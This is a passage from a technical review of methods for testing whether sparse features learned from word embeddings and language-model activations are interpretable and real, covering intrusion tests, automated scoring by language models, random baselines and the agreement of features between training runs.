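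Guessing among five words is right 20% of the time, even with a majority vote, because guessing favours no particular word. The first row of the table is this calculated rate, and the other rows are their results.

| Features tested | Correct | At least two workers agreed | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure guessing | 20% | 52% | 4% |
| GloVe, original | 23% | 76% | 22% |
| GloVe, Faruqui's method | 28% | 74% | 21% |
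| GloVe, SPINE | 68% | 83% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26% | 77% | 18% |
| word2vec, Faruqui's method | 42% | 79% | 28% |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75% | 91% | 48% |

If workers guess blindly whenever they don't recognize the intruder, a score of 68% means that they recognized it in about 60% of the questions and guessed correctly in a fifth of the other 40%. The same correction gives a recognition rate of about 69% for SPINE on word2vec.

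High values in the agreement columns are evidence of purity only if the raters also chose the correct word. On the original GloVe coordinates, at least two workers agreed on 76% of the questions, but only 23% of the answers were correct. So in about half of the questions, a majority chose the same wrong word. This can happen when the top words are unrelated and one of them stands out. In the GloVe list "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", for example, many people would pick "kashmir" because it is the only place name.

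SPINE's lead over Faruqui's method is probably exaggerated. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human ratings, but they ran Faruqui's method with its recommended settings, which Faruqui and colleagues had tuned for judging how similar two words are. Faruqui's method scored 77% in Templeton's test, against 28% and 42% in Subramanian's. The two studies used different vocabularies and settings, so their scores aren't comparable, but a gap that large suggests that the set-up matters as much as the method.

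The test would also miss some mixed features even with better settings. The hospital feature would pass easily, because its transport words are all outside the top four. An evenly mixed feature can pass too. Given "pear, iphone, grape, android, senate", most people would see two fruits and two phone words, and correctly choose "senate".

Narrow features also have an advantage. SPINE's lists became more coherent with 2,000 or more features and less coherent with 500, although with 2,000 or more the vectors did much worse on practical tasks such as classifying texts. Splitting would explain the change in coherence, since four words about baseball are easier to recognize as a group than four words about leisure.

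### Automatic coherence scores

Human raters are slow and cost money, so researchers also calculate how similar a feature's top items are to one another. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, did this for features of sentence vectors:

coherence = average similarity over all pairs among the top n items

They compared each feature's ten strongest sentences in pairs, 45 in all. For image captions, their main similarity measure is a negative distance, so scores closer to zero mean more similar captions. A feature for things lying on other things scored −2.32. A feature for parked vehicles, with a few captions that didn't fit, scored −2.83. A feature they could not interpret scored −3.12, the same as random pairs of captions.

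A pairwise average can detect some mixtures that an intrusion test misses. For "pear, iphone, grape, android", only two of the six pairs are closely related, so the score falls even though people would find the intruder.

Trifonov and colleagues also repeated the calculation with ten sentences drawn at random from all those that activated a feature. This corrects the usual bias towards top examples and takes almost no extra work, and anyone with a word table can do the same.

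The result depends on the similarity measure. Groups of captions with a long shared opening scored about −2 or better, so a feature for a stock phrase can look more coherent than a feature for a concept. The measure used for these figures also relies on word2vec vectors. If the dictionary comes from the same vectors, the score is partly circular, because it is high for any group of words whose vectors are close together, even if that closeness is an error. For example, with fastText vectors, "sing" would probably score well in a group of verbs with the suffix "-ing". Counting how often the words occur together in a different collection of texts would give a more independent measure.

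### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues adapted the intrusion idea to word senses. Their "police lineup" tests whether the decomposition of a word such as "bat" contains the right meanings, not whether any single feature is pure.

The test uses 200 polysemous words with a total of 704 senses from WordNet, a large database of word meanings. College students described each sense with eight related words taken from dictionary entries. For the tool or weapon sense of "axe", these were "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". A person or program sees one of the words and a set of descriptions, some of them for other words, and has to pick the ones that belong to it.

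Their program looks up five atoms for the word and five for each of its inflected forms, such as plurals. For each atom, it shortlists the two descriptions that best fit the atom and the word's own vector together. It then returns the highest-scoring descriptions. When it chose four of 20 descriptions, its precision was 65% and its recall, the share of the true senses it found, was 75%.

The words have 3.5 senses on average, so about 2.6 of the program's four choices were right, compared with about 0.7 for random choice. Arora and colleagues gave the same test to graduate students in science and engineering, and the program did about as well as the non-native speakers among them, who had used English for seven to ten years. With GloVe vectors, precision was 2.3 points lower and recall 5.8 points lower.

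A high score is weak evidence about individual atoms, partly because the program also uses the word's own vector. A stray atom, such as the opera atom in "tie", has little effect on the result if the senses it matches best still score low. An impure atom could even help, since the program could shortlist two true senses of "tie" from a single atom that combined neckwear with electrical wires. Grammatical features have no sense to match. The lineup is useful for checking decompositions, but judging individual features requires a different test.

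### Category lists and knowledge bases

Someone with thousands of features can compare each of them with a ready-made list of concepts. Şenel and colleagues built one called SEMCAT in 2018, with more than 6,500 words in 110 categories. For a category of n words, their score is

score = (number of the category's words among the feature's top λn words) / n

The user chooses λ. At λ = 1, the feature's top n words have to match the category exactly to score 100%. Higher values are more lenient, which is reasonable because no list contains every animal or vehicle. But at λ = 5, a feature can score 100% even when four fifths of the words examined are outside the category. The best-scoring category becomes the feature's label.

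The hospital feature scores 50% for "medical" because it is active on six of the twelve medical words. Suppose the list has no medical category but has a transport category of eight words: ambulance, vehicle, bus, driver, taxi, train, truck and tram. At λ = 1, three of these are among the feature's top eight words, so it scores 38%. At λ = 5, the score counts all five transport words on which the feature is active and rises to 63%. The feature is then wrongly labelled "transport", with a higher score than it had for "medical".

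A good feature can also score poorly because the list lacks its concept. Zhang and colleagues' "superlative" feature, for example, would score poorly on a list of topics such as animals, furniture and sports. One safeguard is to calculate the share of the feature's strength that falls on words anywhere in the list. For the hospital feature and the transport category, that share is 13 out of 50, or 26%, which is a sign that the label is unreliable.

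Balogh, Berend and colleagues used a much larger resource in 2020, the knowledge base ConceptNet, which links words through everyday facts. One of their methods assigns each feature a concept from ConceptNet, and another measures how closely linked a feature's words are. Words with high strengths on a feature were connected by shorter paths than words with zero strength. A larger resource is less likely to lack the right concept, but with thousands of candidate labels, some will fit almost any group of words by chance. Choosing the label using half of a feature's words and scoring it on the other half reduces this problem.

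Fereidouni and colleagues tested one autoencoder against several sets of labels. Its average separability, which measures how distinct a feature's strengths are for different concepts, was 0.43 for emotions, 0.54 for parts of speech and 0.65 for news topics. They gave the maximum score of 1 to any feature active on only one listed concept. If the list included sport but not cookery, a feature active on both would therefore count as perfectly separated.

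### Tests of specificity and sensitivity

For a few concepts, a simple rule can replace the list. Bricken and colleagues used such rules in 2023 to test specificity and sensitivity, which correspond to precision and coverage. For each string s, they estimated

log(P(s | concept) / P(s))

The rule compares how likely a string is in text about the concept with how likely it is in text generally. The rule for DNA models the concept as random sequences of the letters A, T, C and G. The correlation between the rule's result and the feature's strength was 0.80 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

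The figure for base64 is low mostly because the rule also accepts hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F and have a separate feature in the dictionary. The DNA rule was too strict. It missed "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the feature was correctly active. In all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues display for DNA, the feature was active on a real sequence.

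The same thing would happen with a word table. A rule that treats every word ending in "est" as a superlative would miss "most" and "worst", which are both on Zhang and colleagues' list, and wrongly accept "forest" and "harvest". Someone who uses a rule should check the words on which the rule and the feature disagree before lowering the feature's score.

No simple rule can recognize an abstract concept, so in 2024 Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. A rating of 0 meant that the feature's description was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was vaguely related or related only to distant parts, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it fitted them cleanly.

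Strong activations fitted the descriptions better than weak ones did. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and bridges, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't describe a typical feature.

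They found sensitivity harder to measure, because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to collect and a feature may cover something narrower than its description. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, and the feature for the bridge was strongly active each time. Unbiased examples are easier to collect for a word table, because a person or program can go through the whole finite vocabulary, but a feature may still be narrower than its description.

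### One language model describes, another predicts

Automated scoring tests a feature's description by using it to predict the feature's activity. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, had one language model describe a feature and a second predict its activity from the description. The second model can also be a separate run of the first, as long as it is given only the description. If the predictions match the feature's actual activity, the description is good and the feature probably has a recognizable meaning.

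OpenAI researchers developed the method for neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied their scores to learned features. The original test texts combined the strongest examples with random ones. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly all random text, so the second model only had to distinguish the strongest examples from texts where the feature was inactive. A feature that responded weakly to several concepts could still score well.

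Bricken and colleagues changed the sampling. Claude predicted each feature's strength on every token of 60 nine-token snippets, half of which came from across the feature's whole range of strengths. The score was the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the true values, and a feature scored zero if Claude predicted the same value everywhere. Learned features scored much better than neurons.

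They also had a person check the features, because they trusted no metric more than human judgement. One author scored 412 bands of strength from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. He judged separately whether each band fitted the overall explanation. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The weaker bands fitted less well. The scoring was careful, but it relied on one person's judgement.

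A second automatic test used the language model's output. Claude had to pick out the tokens that a feature makes more likely, using only the feature's description. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. Word2vec and GloVe vectors have no output to test in this way.

Many researchers have since replaced numerical predictions with a simpler yes-or-no task. The judging model gets a shuffled set of examples and marks the ones where it expects the feature to be active. This takes less compute, but it doesn't measure how strongly the feature is active, and the score depends heavily on which inactive examples are in the set.

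Two papers from 2025 address other faults. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose point out that a clear feature may get a low score because its description is poor. Their alternatives don't use descriptions, and one is a version of the intrusion test. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu test whether features are inactive on texts where they should be active. They had a language model write new texts similar to those on which a feature was active, then checked whether the feature was active on the new texts too. Many features that looked interpretable were often inactive on them. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, as one would expect if narrower features absorb parts of broader ones.

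### Adapting automated scoring to single words

The judging model gets only words and their strengths, because a word table contains no sentences. The method still works, but the choice of test words matters even more.

The describing model should see only some of the words that activate the feature, with their strengths, and the test should use the rest. Otherwise a description that lists the words would score perfectly. Both groups should cover the whole range of strengths. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum into 11 equal bands and sampled from each. SPINE's strengths are mostly close to 0 or 1, so its middle bands would be nearly empty.

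The inactive words should include near misses, words that seem to fit the description but have zero strength. One way to find them is to list the words whose vectors are closest to the feature's direction and keep the inactive ones. Another is to take inactive words from the same category in an independent list.

For example, suppose a language model describes the hospital feature as "medical words", and a judge applies that description without mistakes. In the hardest test below, the near misses are the six medical words that don't activate the feature and four transport words that don't activate it either (train, truck, tram and van).

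| Test words | Score for "medical words" | Score for "medical and transport words" |
|---|---|---|
| Top five active words, five random inactive words | 100% | 100% |
| All ten active words, ten random inactive words | 80% | 100% |
| All ten active words, ten near misses | 50% | 50% |

The two descriptions score the same on the first test. The broader one scores higher on the second because that test includes the weak transport words. With near misses, neither does better than guessing, but they make different errors. "Medical words" accepts six of the ten active words and rejects four of the ten near misses, while "medical and transport words" accepts all ten active words and all ten near misses. Reporting separate error rates for active words and near misses shows this difference.

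Near misses can make a test unfairly hard. If "surgeon" has zero strength because a narrower feature absorbed it, "medical words" may still be the most useful description, and the low score reflects a gap in the feature's coverage. Contorting the description to exclude surgeons would be a mistake.

Without context, a language model judge might also reject "queen" from a "bedding" feature because it reads the word as royalty rather than a bed size. The judge therefore needs instructions to accept a word if any of its common senses fits. This rule makes the judge more lenient, so it should apply to the inactive words too. For a language model's tokens, the judge also needs a few complete words containing each fragment, since "odcast" is hard to place without "podcast". Active and inactive words should be about equally common, or the judge may succeed just by separating familiar words from rare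 ones.

Finally, a test with equal numbers of active and inactive words makes a description look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 100 words out of 50,000, and the judge is right about 95% of both the active and the inactive words. Applied to the whole vocabulary, the description would select 95 of the active words and 2,495 of the 49,900 inactive ones. Fewer than 4% of the selected words would activate the feature. An estimate of precision for the whole vocabulary has to weight the error rates on inactive words and on near misses by the number of each in the vocabulary.

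## Testing whether a pure-looking feature is really in the embeddings

A feature with a coherent word list may be a real building block of the vectors. But the algorithm may also have picked its direction from many that work equally well, or the feature may reflect a quirk of the training text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have used theory, artificial words, random baselines, repeated training and edits.

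### Why a word's senses should add up

The best theoretical reason to expect real building blocks is the argument by Arora and colleagues that a word's vector averages over its senses. The full version of their topic model draws the topic vector c for each window of n words from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It then draws the words independently of one another, each with probability

P(w | c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

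where v_w is the vector of word w and Z_c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The argument compares two guesses about the topic. Given only the word w, the best guess is a fixed matrix times v_w. Given all n words, it is a different fixed matrix times the sum of their vectors. The guess from w alone must equal the average of the fuller guesses over all windows that contain w, which leads to

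v_w ≈ A × (average vector of the words in windows containing w)

with the same matrix A for every word.

Now suppose someone marks each "tie" in the text as neckwear or as a drawn match and learns a separate vector for each, leaving all other vectors alone. Averaging over all the windows that contain "tie" then gives the weighted average described earlier:

v_tie ≈ (f₁ v_neckwear + f₂ v_match) / (f₁ + f₂)

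where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of occurrences of the two senses.

Real text meets the assumptions only partly. Words in a window depend on one another through grammar as well as topic. The assumption that Z_c depends only on the length of c is reasonable if word vectors point fairly evenly in all directions, but real ones tend to share a component. The text also has to be long enough for the averages to stabilize.

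The formula for averages still works well in practice. Arora and colleagues fitted the matrix A on two thirds of the words in a GloVe table and used it to predict the vectors of the rest from their contexts. Cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.94 to 0.96, compared with about 0.58 without A. Much of A's effect comes from shrinking the directions of very common words. For one group of contexts of "access", the words nearest to the plain average were "and", "a", "to" and "the", but after multiplication by A they were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

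The theorem covers one word at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the neckwear part of "tie" shares a direction with "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues expect it to, because a clothing topic should have a high dot product with all three words, but confirming this requires learning a dictionary.

### Artificial words with two known senses

Nobody has separate vectors for the senses of real words, so Arora and colleagues created artificial words with known senses. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the text. "Granite" and "nurse" might both become "granite_nurse". They then trained vectors for the new words, keeping the vectors of unaffected words fixed, and compared these new vectors with the weighted averages that the theorem predicts.

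The table gives averages over five runs for GloVe and for SN, the paper's own embedding method. Relative error is the squared distance between the learned and predicted vectors, divided by the squared length of the predicted vector.

| Pairs merged | GloVe cosine | GloVe relative error | SN cosine | SN relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
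| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Merging 30,000 pairs replaces about 90% of the vocabulary, so lower agreement is unsurprising. Most of a merged word's neighbours are merged words too, and the original vectors no longer describe its senses well. This doesn't explain SN's drop at 1,000 pairs, which involve only about 3% of the vocabulary. All of these cosines are still far above chance, since two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. In a variant with word2vec, Arora and colleagues retrained every vector from a random start, aligned the new table with the old one, and got cosines of 0.86 to 0.92.

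The test is weaker for rare senses. Word frequencies are very uneven, so one word in a random pair is often much more common than the other. If it is nine times as common, the predicted vector is 0.9 times the common word's vector plus 0.1 times the rare word's. When the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the common word's vector has a cosine of 0.99 with this prediction. A merged vector with no trace of the rare sense would therefore pass easily. Using pairs of equally common words would make the test harder to pass.

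Random pairs are also unrelated in meaning, while the senses of a real word often overlap. Arora and colleagues made a vector for each sense of a real word by applying their averaging formula to the sense's WordNet definition and example sentences. They then measured how closely a combination of these sense vectors could match the word's own vector. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for word2vec and 0.76 for SN. It would be about √(3/300) = 0.1 with three random vectors in place of the senses.

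The cosine of 0.72 is weak evidence that the senses of "tie" add up. Definitions of "tie" consist largely of related words, and WordNet's example sentences usually contain the word itself, so the cosine would probably be fairly high even if the senses didn't add up. A cosine of 0.72 also leaves 1 − 0.72² = 48% of the vector's squared length unexplained. The artificial words are better evidence, and they support the claim that common, unrelated senses approximately add up.

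Arora and colleagues also used the atoms to judge how similar two words are in given sentences. On about 2,000 pairs of words, the correlation with human judgements was 0.652, against 0.573 for plain GloVe vectors and 0.622 for word2vec. But the plain vectors don't depend on the sentences, so the improvement may come from using context rather than from this way of dividing the vectors.

### Comparison with meaningless vectors

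If a procedure also finds readable features in meaningless data, its results on real data are hard to interpret. The simplest control is to randomly reassign the words to the vectors after fitting the dictionary. This changes each feature's word list but not the features, the sparsity or the reconstruction error. If a reader can still name a fifth of the features from the shuffled lists, some of the names given to the real features may also describe patterns that aren't there.

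Other controls use the same words but different directions. Zhang and colleagues write that principal component analysis (PCA) of all the word vectors makes relations such as country and currency "entirely opaque", but they don't measure this. An intrusion test on principal components would show how much of a dictionary's coherence comes from sparsity. The original coordinates are another baseline, which scored only slightly above guessing in Subramanian and colleagues' tests of SPINE.

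Directions taken from actual words are a much tougher baseline. In Templeton's intrusion test, people did slightly better on a dictionary made mostly of word vectors than on learned features. Coherent lists are therefore good evidence that related words lie close together in the embedding table, but poor evidence that a learned direction is special.

Another control is to train on noise instead of the embeddings. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GloVe vectors and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. They compared how sparse the feature strengths were at each level of explained variance. The gap between GloVe and noise was smaller than the gap they had found between noise and artificial data made from known sparse features. Passing GloVe vectors or noise through a small,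 untrained random network made both easier to describe sparsely. These results, which come from a single run, suggest that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is weak evidence of real features. A stricter control would use noise that also matches the correlations between coordinates, because those alone can make vectors easier to reconstruct.

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues tested automated scoring on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used Pythia, an open family of language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of several versions of each.

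| Version | Random part |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Re-randomized, original embeddings | All weights except the input and output tables |
| Re-randomized, new embeddings | All weights |
| Initial | All weights, as they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector for a token each time it occurs, in the trained model |

Re-randomizing meant replacing each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as coordinates, with 32 features active per token, and were trained on 100 million tokens. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 random features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in a text. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

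In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control's curve stayed close to chance. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

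Most features from the randomized models were for single tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues found that a feature's activity was spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in later layers of the randomized ones. Some of the model-generated descriptions were also fanciful. One feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but was described as covering people or entities with authority over something.

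Scores collapsed only when tokens had no consistent vectors. An embedding table gives every token a consistent vector by definition, even if its numbers are random. A dictionary nearly as large as the vocabulary could therefore give many tokens in a random table their own feature, and "the token 'papers'" would accurately describe one of those features. High automated scores for such a dictionary would not be evidence that the language model had learned anything.

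A random table is very unlikely to produce a feature for dozens of medical words, because nothing in it groups those words together. If 1% of the vocabulary is medical, the chance that ten randomly drawn words are all medical is 1 in 10²⁰. The "medical" list from Zhang and colleagues' 1,000-feature dictionary must therefore reflect structure in the GloVe vectors, though other ways of dividing that structure could be equally good.

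### Agreement between training runs

If the embeddings determine the features, two dictionaries trained from different random starting points should contain the same features. Researchers usually test this by pairing the features of the two dictionaries one to one, so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, and counting the pairs that match closely.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Features also differed between runs in three language models and several types of SAE. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but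 does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They matched each feature to one in the reference SAE, once by encoder weights and once by direction. In the table, "same partner" means that both methods picked the same reference feature, and "close match" means that both cosine similarities were also at least 0.7. The figures are for Gemma-2-2B.

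| Training tokens | L1 penalty, same partner | L1 penalty, close match | Top-k type, same partner | Top-k type, close match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner is a weak form of agreement. In one example, the partner of a feature for medical topics such as cancer was a feature for mathematical expressions and code. At 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, so two dictionaries can rebuild the data about equally well while sharing less than half of their features.

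These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position number in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random numbers. A shared start can make features match even if the data don't determine them. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the reported stability of one type of SAE, the archetypal SAE, to a shared start.

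In an ordinary SAE, the encoder weights that detect a feature can point in a different direction from the decoder weights that rebuild it. The dot product of the two tends to be close to either 1 or 0, and features near 1 are more likely to have a close match in another dictionary (a correlation of 0.65). The dot product correlates less strongly with automated interpretability scores (0.32). Brzozowski and Chung also propose fixing it at 1 for every feature, which made dictionaries from different runs more similar. Anyone with a single SAE trained on word embeddings can use these dot products as a quick warning sign, though the correlations come from SAEs trained on activations.

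A feature that changes between runs may still reflect real structure, because different runs can describe the same subspace with different directions. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). No direction from one run has a cosine above 0.8 with a direction from the other, but both pairs span the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on a large scale. The unstable features changed individually, but groups of them spanned subspaces that reappeared in each run. Reconstruction and prediction depended mostly on the stable features. Each unstable feature contributed little, and many responded to rare spellings or fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled distinct features from several runs to build more stable SAEs that explained as much variance as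 before.

*Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023), an older report on word vectors, gives a worse result. The top five features from two runs of SPINE overlapped by only 7%. Xia and Zhu attribute this to methods choosing more or less arbitrarily among similar directions, and they use the result to motivate their own method. They don't explain how they matched features between the runs. If they compared position numbers, two identical dictionaries in a different order would also seem to disagree. Arora and colleagues compared directions when setting the size of their dictionary and found that a large share of features recurred.

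Repeated runs take little compute for a word table, and the share of close matches is easy to report beside the purity scores. A stricter test would also retrain the word vectors on a different half of the text. The two tables would then have different coordinate systems, so the test would have to compare how strong each feature is on the words they share. If a "medical" feature is strong on the same words in both cases, it doesn't depend on the dictionary's random start or on the particular sentences in one half.

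### Adding and subtracting features

Zhang and colleagues add four times the "female" feature to "king" and get a vector nearest to "queen", which resembles the classic analogy. Similarly, "good" plus "superlative" gives "best", "Italy" plus "national" gives "Italian", and "soldier" minus "military" gives "man". Multiplying the feature by four makes the added vector large, but still shorter than a typical word vector, whose length is about 7.2.

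The result for "king" is less impressive than it seems. If the feature is perpendicular to the vector for "king", the sum still has a cosine of 0.87 with "king". Analogy tests usually exclude the starting word for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did. With "king" excluded, "queen" may be one of the closest words even without the feature. "Queen" is also second on the "female" feature's word list, so the algorithm used "queen" to learn the direction being tested.

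A proper test of feature arithmetic would add each feature to every suitable word, with the multiplier fixed in advance, and compare the success rate with that of random directions of the same length. It would also leave some words out when fitting the features. If adding a "female" feature learned without "queen" and "policewoman" still produced both words, that would be much better evidence that the feature is really in the embeddings.

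The analogy scores cover many more cases. For "wife − husband + policeman", ordinary vector arithmetic returns "policemen" instead of "policewoman". The feature-group filter described earlier should rule out "policemen", because here it requires an answer more strongly female than the male words in the set. With GloVe, such filters raised overall accuracy by about 5 points. Accuracy rose by about 7 points on questions about grammar and about 2.5 on questions about meaning. Across the 14 question types, changes ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 21.

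Part of the gain may have little to do with the quality of the features. Every male word in the set is automatically ruled out, since none can be more strongly female than every male word in the set, itself included. Deleting those words from the possible answers would have the same effect, so the method needs to be compared with this simpler filter. Zhang and colleagues also don't describe choosing feature groups on one set of questions and testing them on another. If they picked the groups by looking at the test questions, the reported improvement is too high. Comparing the learned groups with a random group of the same size, or with a single direction averaged from a few example pairs, would show how much they add.

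They also wrote three new sets of questions based on features in the dictionary, such as "entertain is to entertainer as poem is to poet". GloVe accuracy on these rose from 59.56% to 67.21%, and on the profession questions from 36.26% to 53.80%. The test favours these features because the questions were based on them.

Even after these discounts, the gains appear for four kinds of word vectors and most types of question, so the feature groups probably pick up distinctions that a plain nearest-word search misses. But the scores don't establish that each feature in a group is pure, because a group can work well even if its features are mixed.

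### Features of the vectors that mislead about the language

A direction can be real in every sense above and still be misleading about English. Examples are the present-tense component of "sing" in fastText and the "bedding" component of "king" in GloVe vectors trained on the web. Repeated dictionary runs on the same embedding tables would probably find both components each time, since they aren't random.

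Zhang and colleagues compared embedding tables to find where such oddities came from. An oddity that appears in fastText but not in GloVe or word2vec probably comes from the embedding method. One that appears in GloVe vectors trained on web text but not in those trained on Wikipedia probably comes from the text. To confirm the second explanation, they counted how often "king" occurred near bedding words in Wikipedia. This kind of check needs more than the dictionary and the embedding table, so someone with only a ready-made set of vectors can't always do it.

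### Structure that sparse sums may miss

In the usual account of superposition, a model calculates features and then compresses them into a space with fewer dimensions. jake_mendel argues that this account fits a language model's embedding table poorly because the model calculates nothing before it looks up a token. The input is just the token's identity, which the rows of the table already describe sparsely. If "nurse" and "clinic" share a medical direction, it needs another explanation.

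Related tokens may share a direction because a later layer can then respond to, say, a medical direction with one set of weights instead of learning about each medical token separately. Training would then store useful groupings in the embedding table. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the groupings have to be sparse sums.

jake_mendel suggests following the error of a well-solved sparse description through training, as described earlier. He also suggests filling GPT-2's table with random vectors, training the rest of the model from scratch without changing the table, and measuring how much worse it gets. Another version would replace one row at a time with random numbers and continue training. In his view, if random tables do much worse and the error of the sparse description doesn't shrink towards zero, the table contains important structure outside the superposition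 account.

That conclusion needs another step, because the important structure might be entirely in the part that sparse sums describe well, and the remaining error might be harmless. A more direct test would replace every row of the embedding table with its sparse sum, measure how much worse the model's predictions get, and compare this with the effect of random changes of the same size. GPT-2 also uses the embedding table to score possible next tokens, so freezing it would restrict the model's output as well as its input. Separate input and output tables would avoid this problem.

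Researchers have run parts of these experiments. Deng and colleagues solved for sparse strengths on several finished embedding tables, but didn't track the error through training. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) reports an experiment similar to the random-table one, on a small language model with 38 million parameters. A version with frozen random embeddings that learned everything else did only slightly better than a version that learned only its embeddings. Embeddings were also the most important single component. These results suggest that a learned table matters a great deal, at least in a model of this size.

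Other experiments differ more from the proposal. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), by Zhong and Andreas, reverses it by training the embeddings and freezing the random layers in between. Such models can learn some algorithmic tasks. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) uses frozen embedding tables in models of up to 500 million parameters, but builds the vectors from how characters look, so they aren't random.

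*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that leaving the vectors of rare tokens at their random starting values improved a six-layer model's predictions of frequent tokens and spread the vectors in the embedding table more evenly. Some of the structure in an ordinary table is therefore a side effect of training, and it can be harmful. A feature that groups rare tokens regardless of meaning could describe the table accurately and still represent nothing the model needs.

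A circle is the best-known candidate for structure that separate features describe badly. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that days of the week and months of the year are arranged in circles in language models' activations. That isn't direct evidence about embedding tables, but a calculation shows how a dictionary would represent such a circle. In this calculation, the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle in two coordinates, with Monday at (1, 0), and the dictionary has four features that point right, up, left and down.

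| Feature | Active days and strengths |
|---|---|
| Right | Monday 1.00, Tuesday 0.62, Sunday 0.62 |
| Up | Wednesday 0.97, Tuesday 0.78, Thursday 0.43 |
| Left | Thursday 0.90, Friday 0.90, Wednesday 0.22, Saturday 0.22 |
| Down | Saturday 0.97, Sunday 0.78, Friday 0.43 |

The four features reconstruct each day's vector exactly, with at most two active at a time. A reader would probably call the last one "weekend" and count it as pure, even though rotating all four directions by the same angle gives an equally exact dictionary with different word lists. No single feature shows that the days form a circle, and since the reconstruction is exact anyway, a low error can't rule out circular structure. Repeated runs might reveal it if the individual directions change while the plane they span stays the same. Plotting the words in that plane would show the circle. The unstable features that Gerasimov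 and colleagues describe mostly fired on rare surface forms, so circles are unlikely to explain most of them.

jake_mendel also asks about matrix binding, in which a relation multiplies a vector by a matrix instead of adding a direction. If capitals work by addition, "Beijing" minus "China" should be about the same as "Tehran" minus "Iran". If they work by a matrix, the difference varies by country, but one matrix still turns each country's vector into its capital's. Zhang and colleagues' analogy results leave room for either. Plain addition and subtraction answered most questions correctly, but for one of the 14 types of question the accuracy with GloVe was only 20%. The vectors may lack the necessary information for those questions, or the relation may not be a constant difference. Fitting a matrix on half of the word pairs and testing it on the other half would help to separate the two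 explanations, as long as there are enough pairs. An unrestricted matrix for 300 coordinates has 90,000 numbers, so it could fit a short list of countries perfectly without having found any relation at all.

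## Choosing between the embedding table and model activations

People can decompose either a language model's embedding table or its activations into features. The mathematics is the same, but the criteria for a pure feature differ because the table has one vector per token, while each occurrence of a token in a text has its own activation.

### One vector per word or one per occurrence

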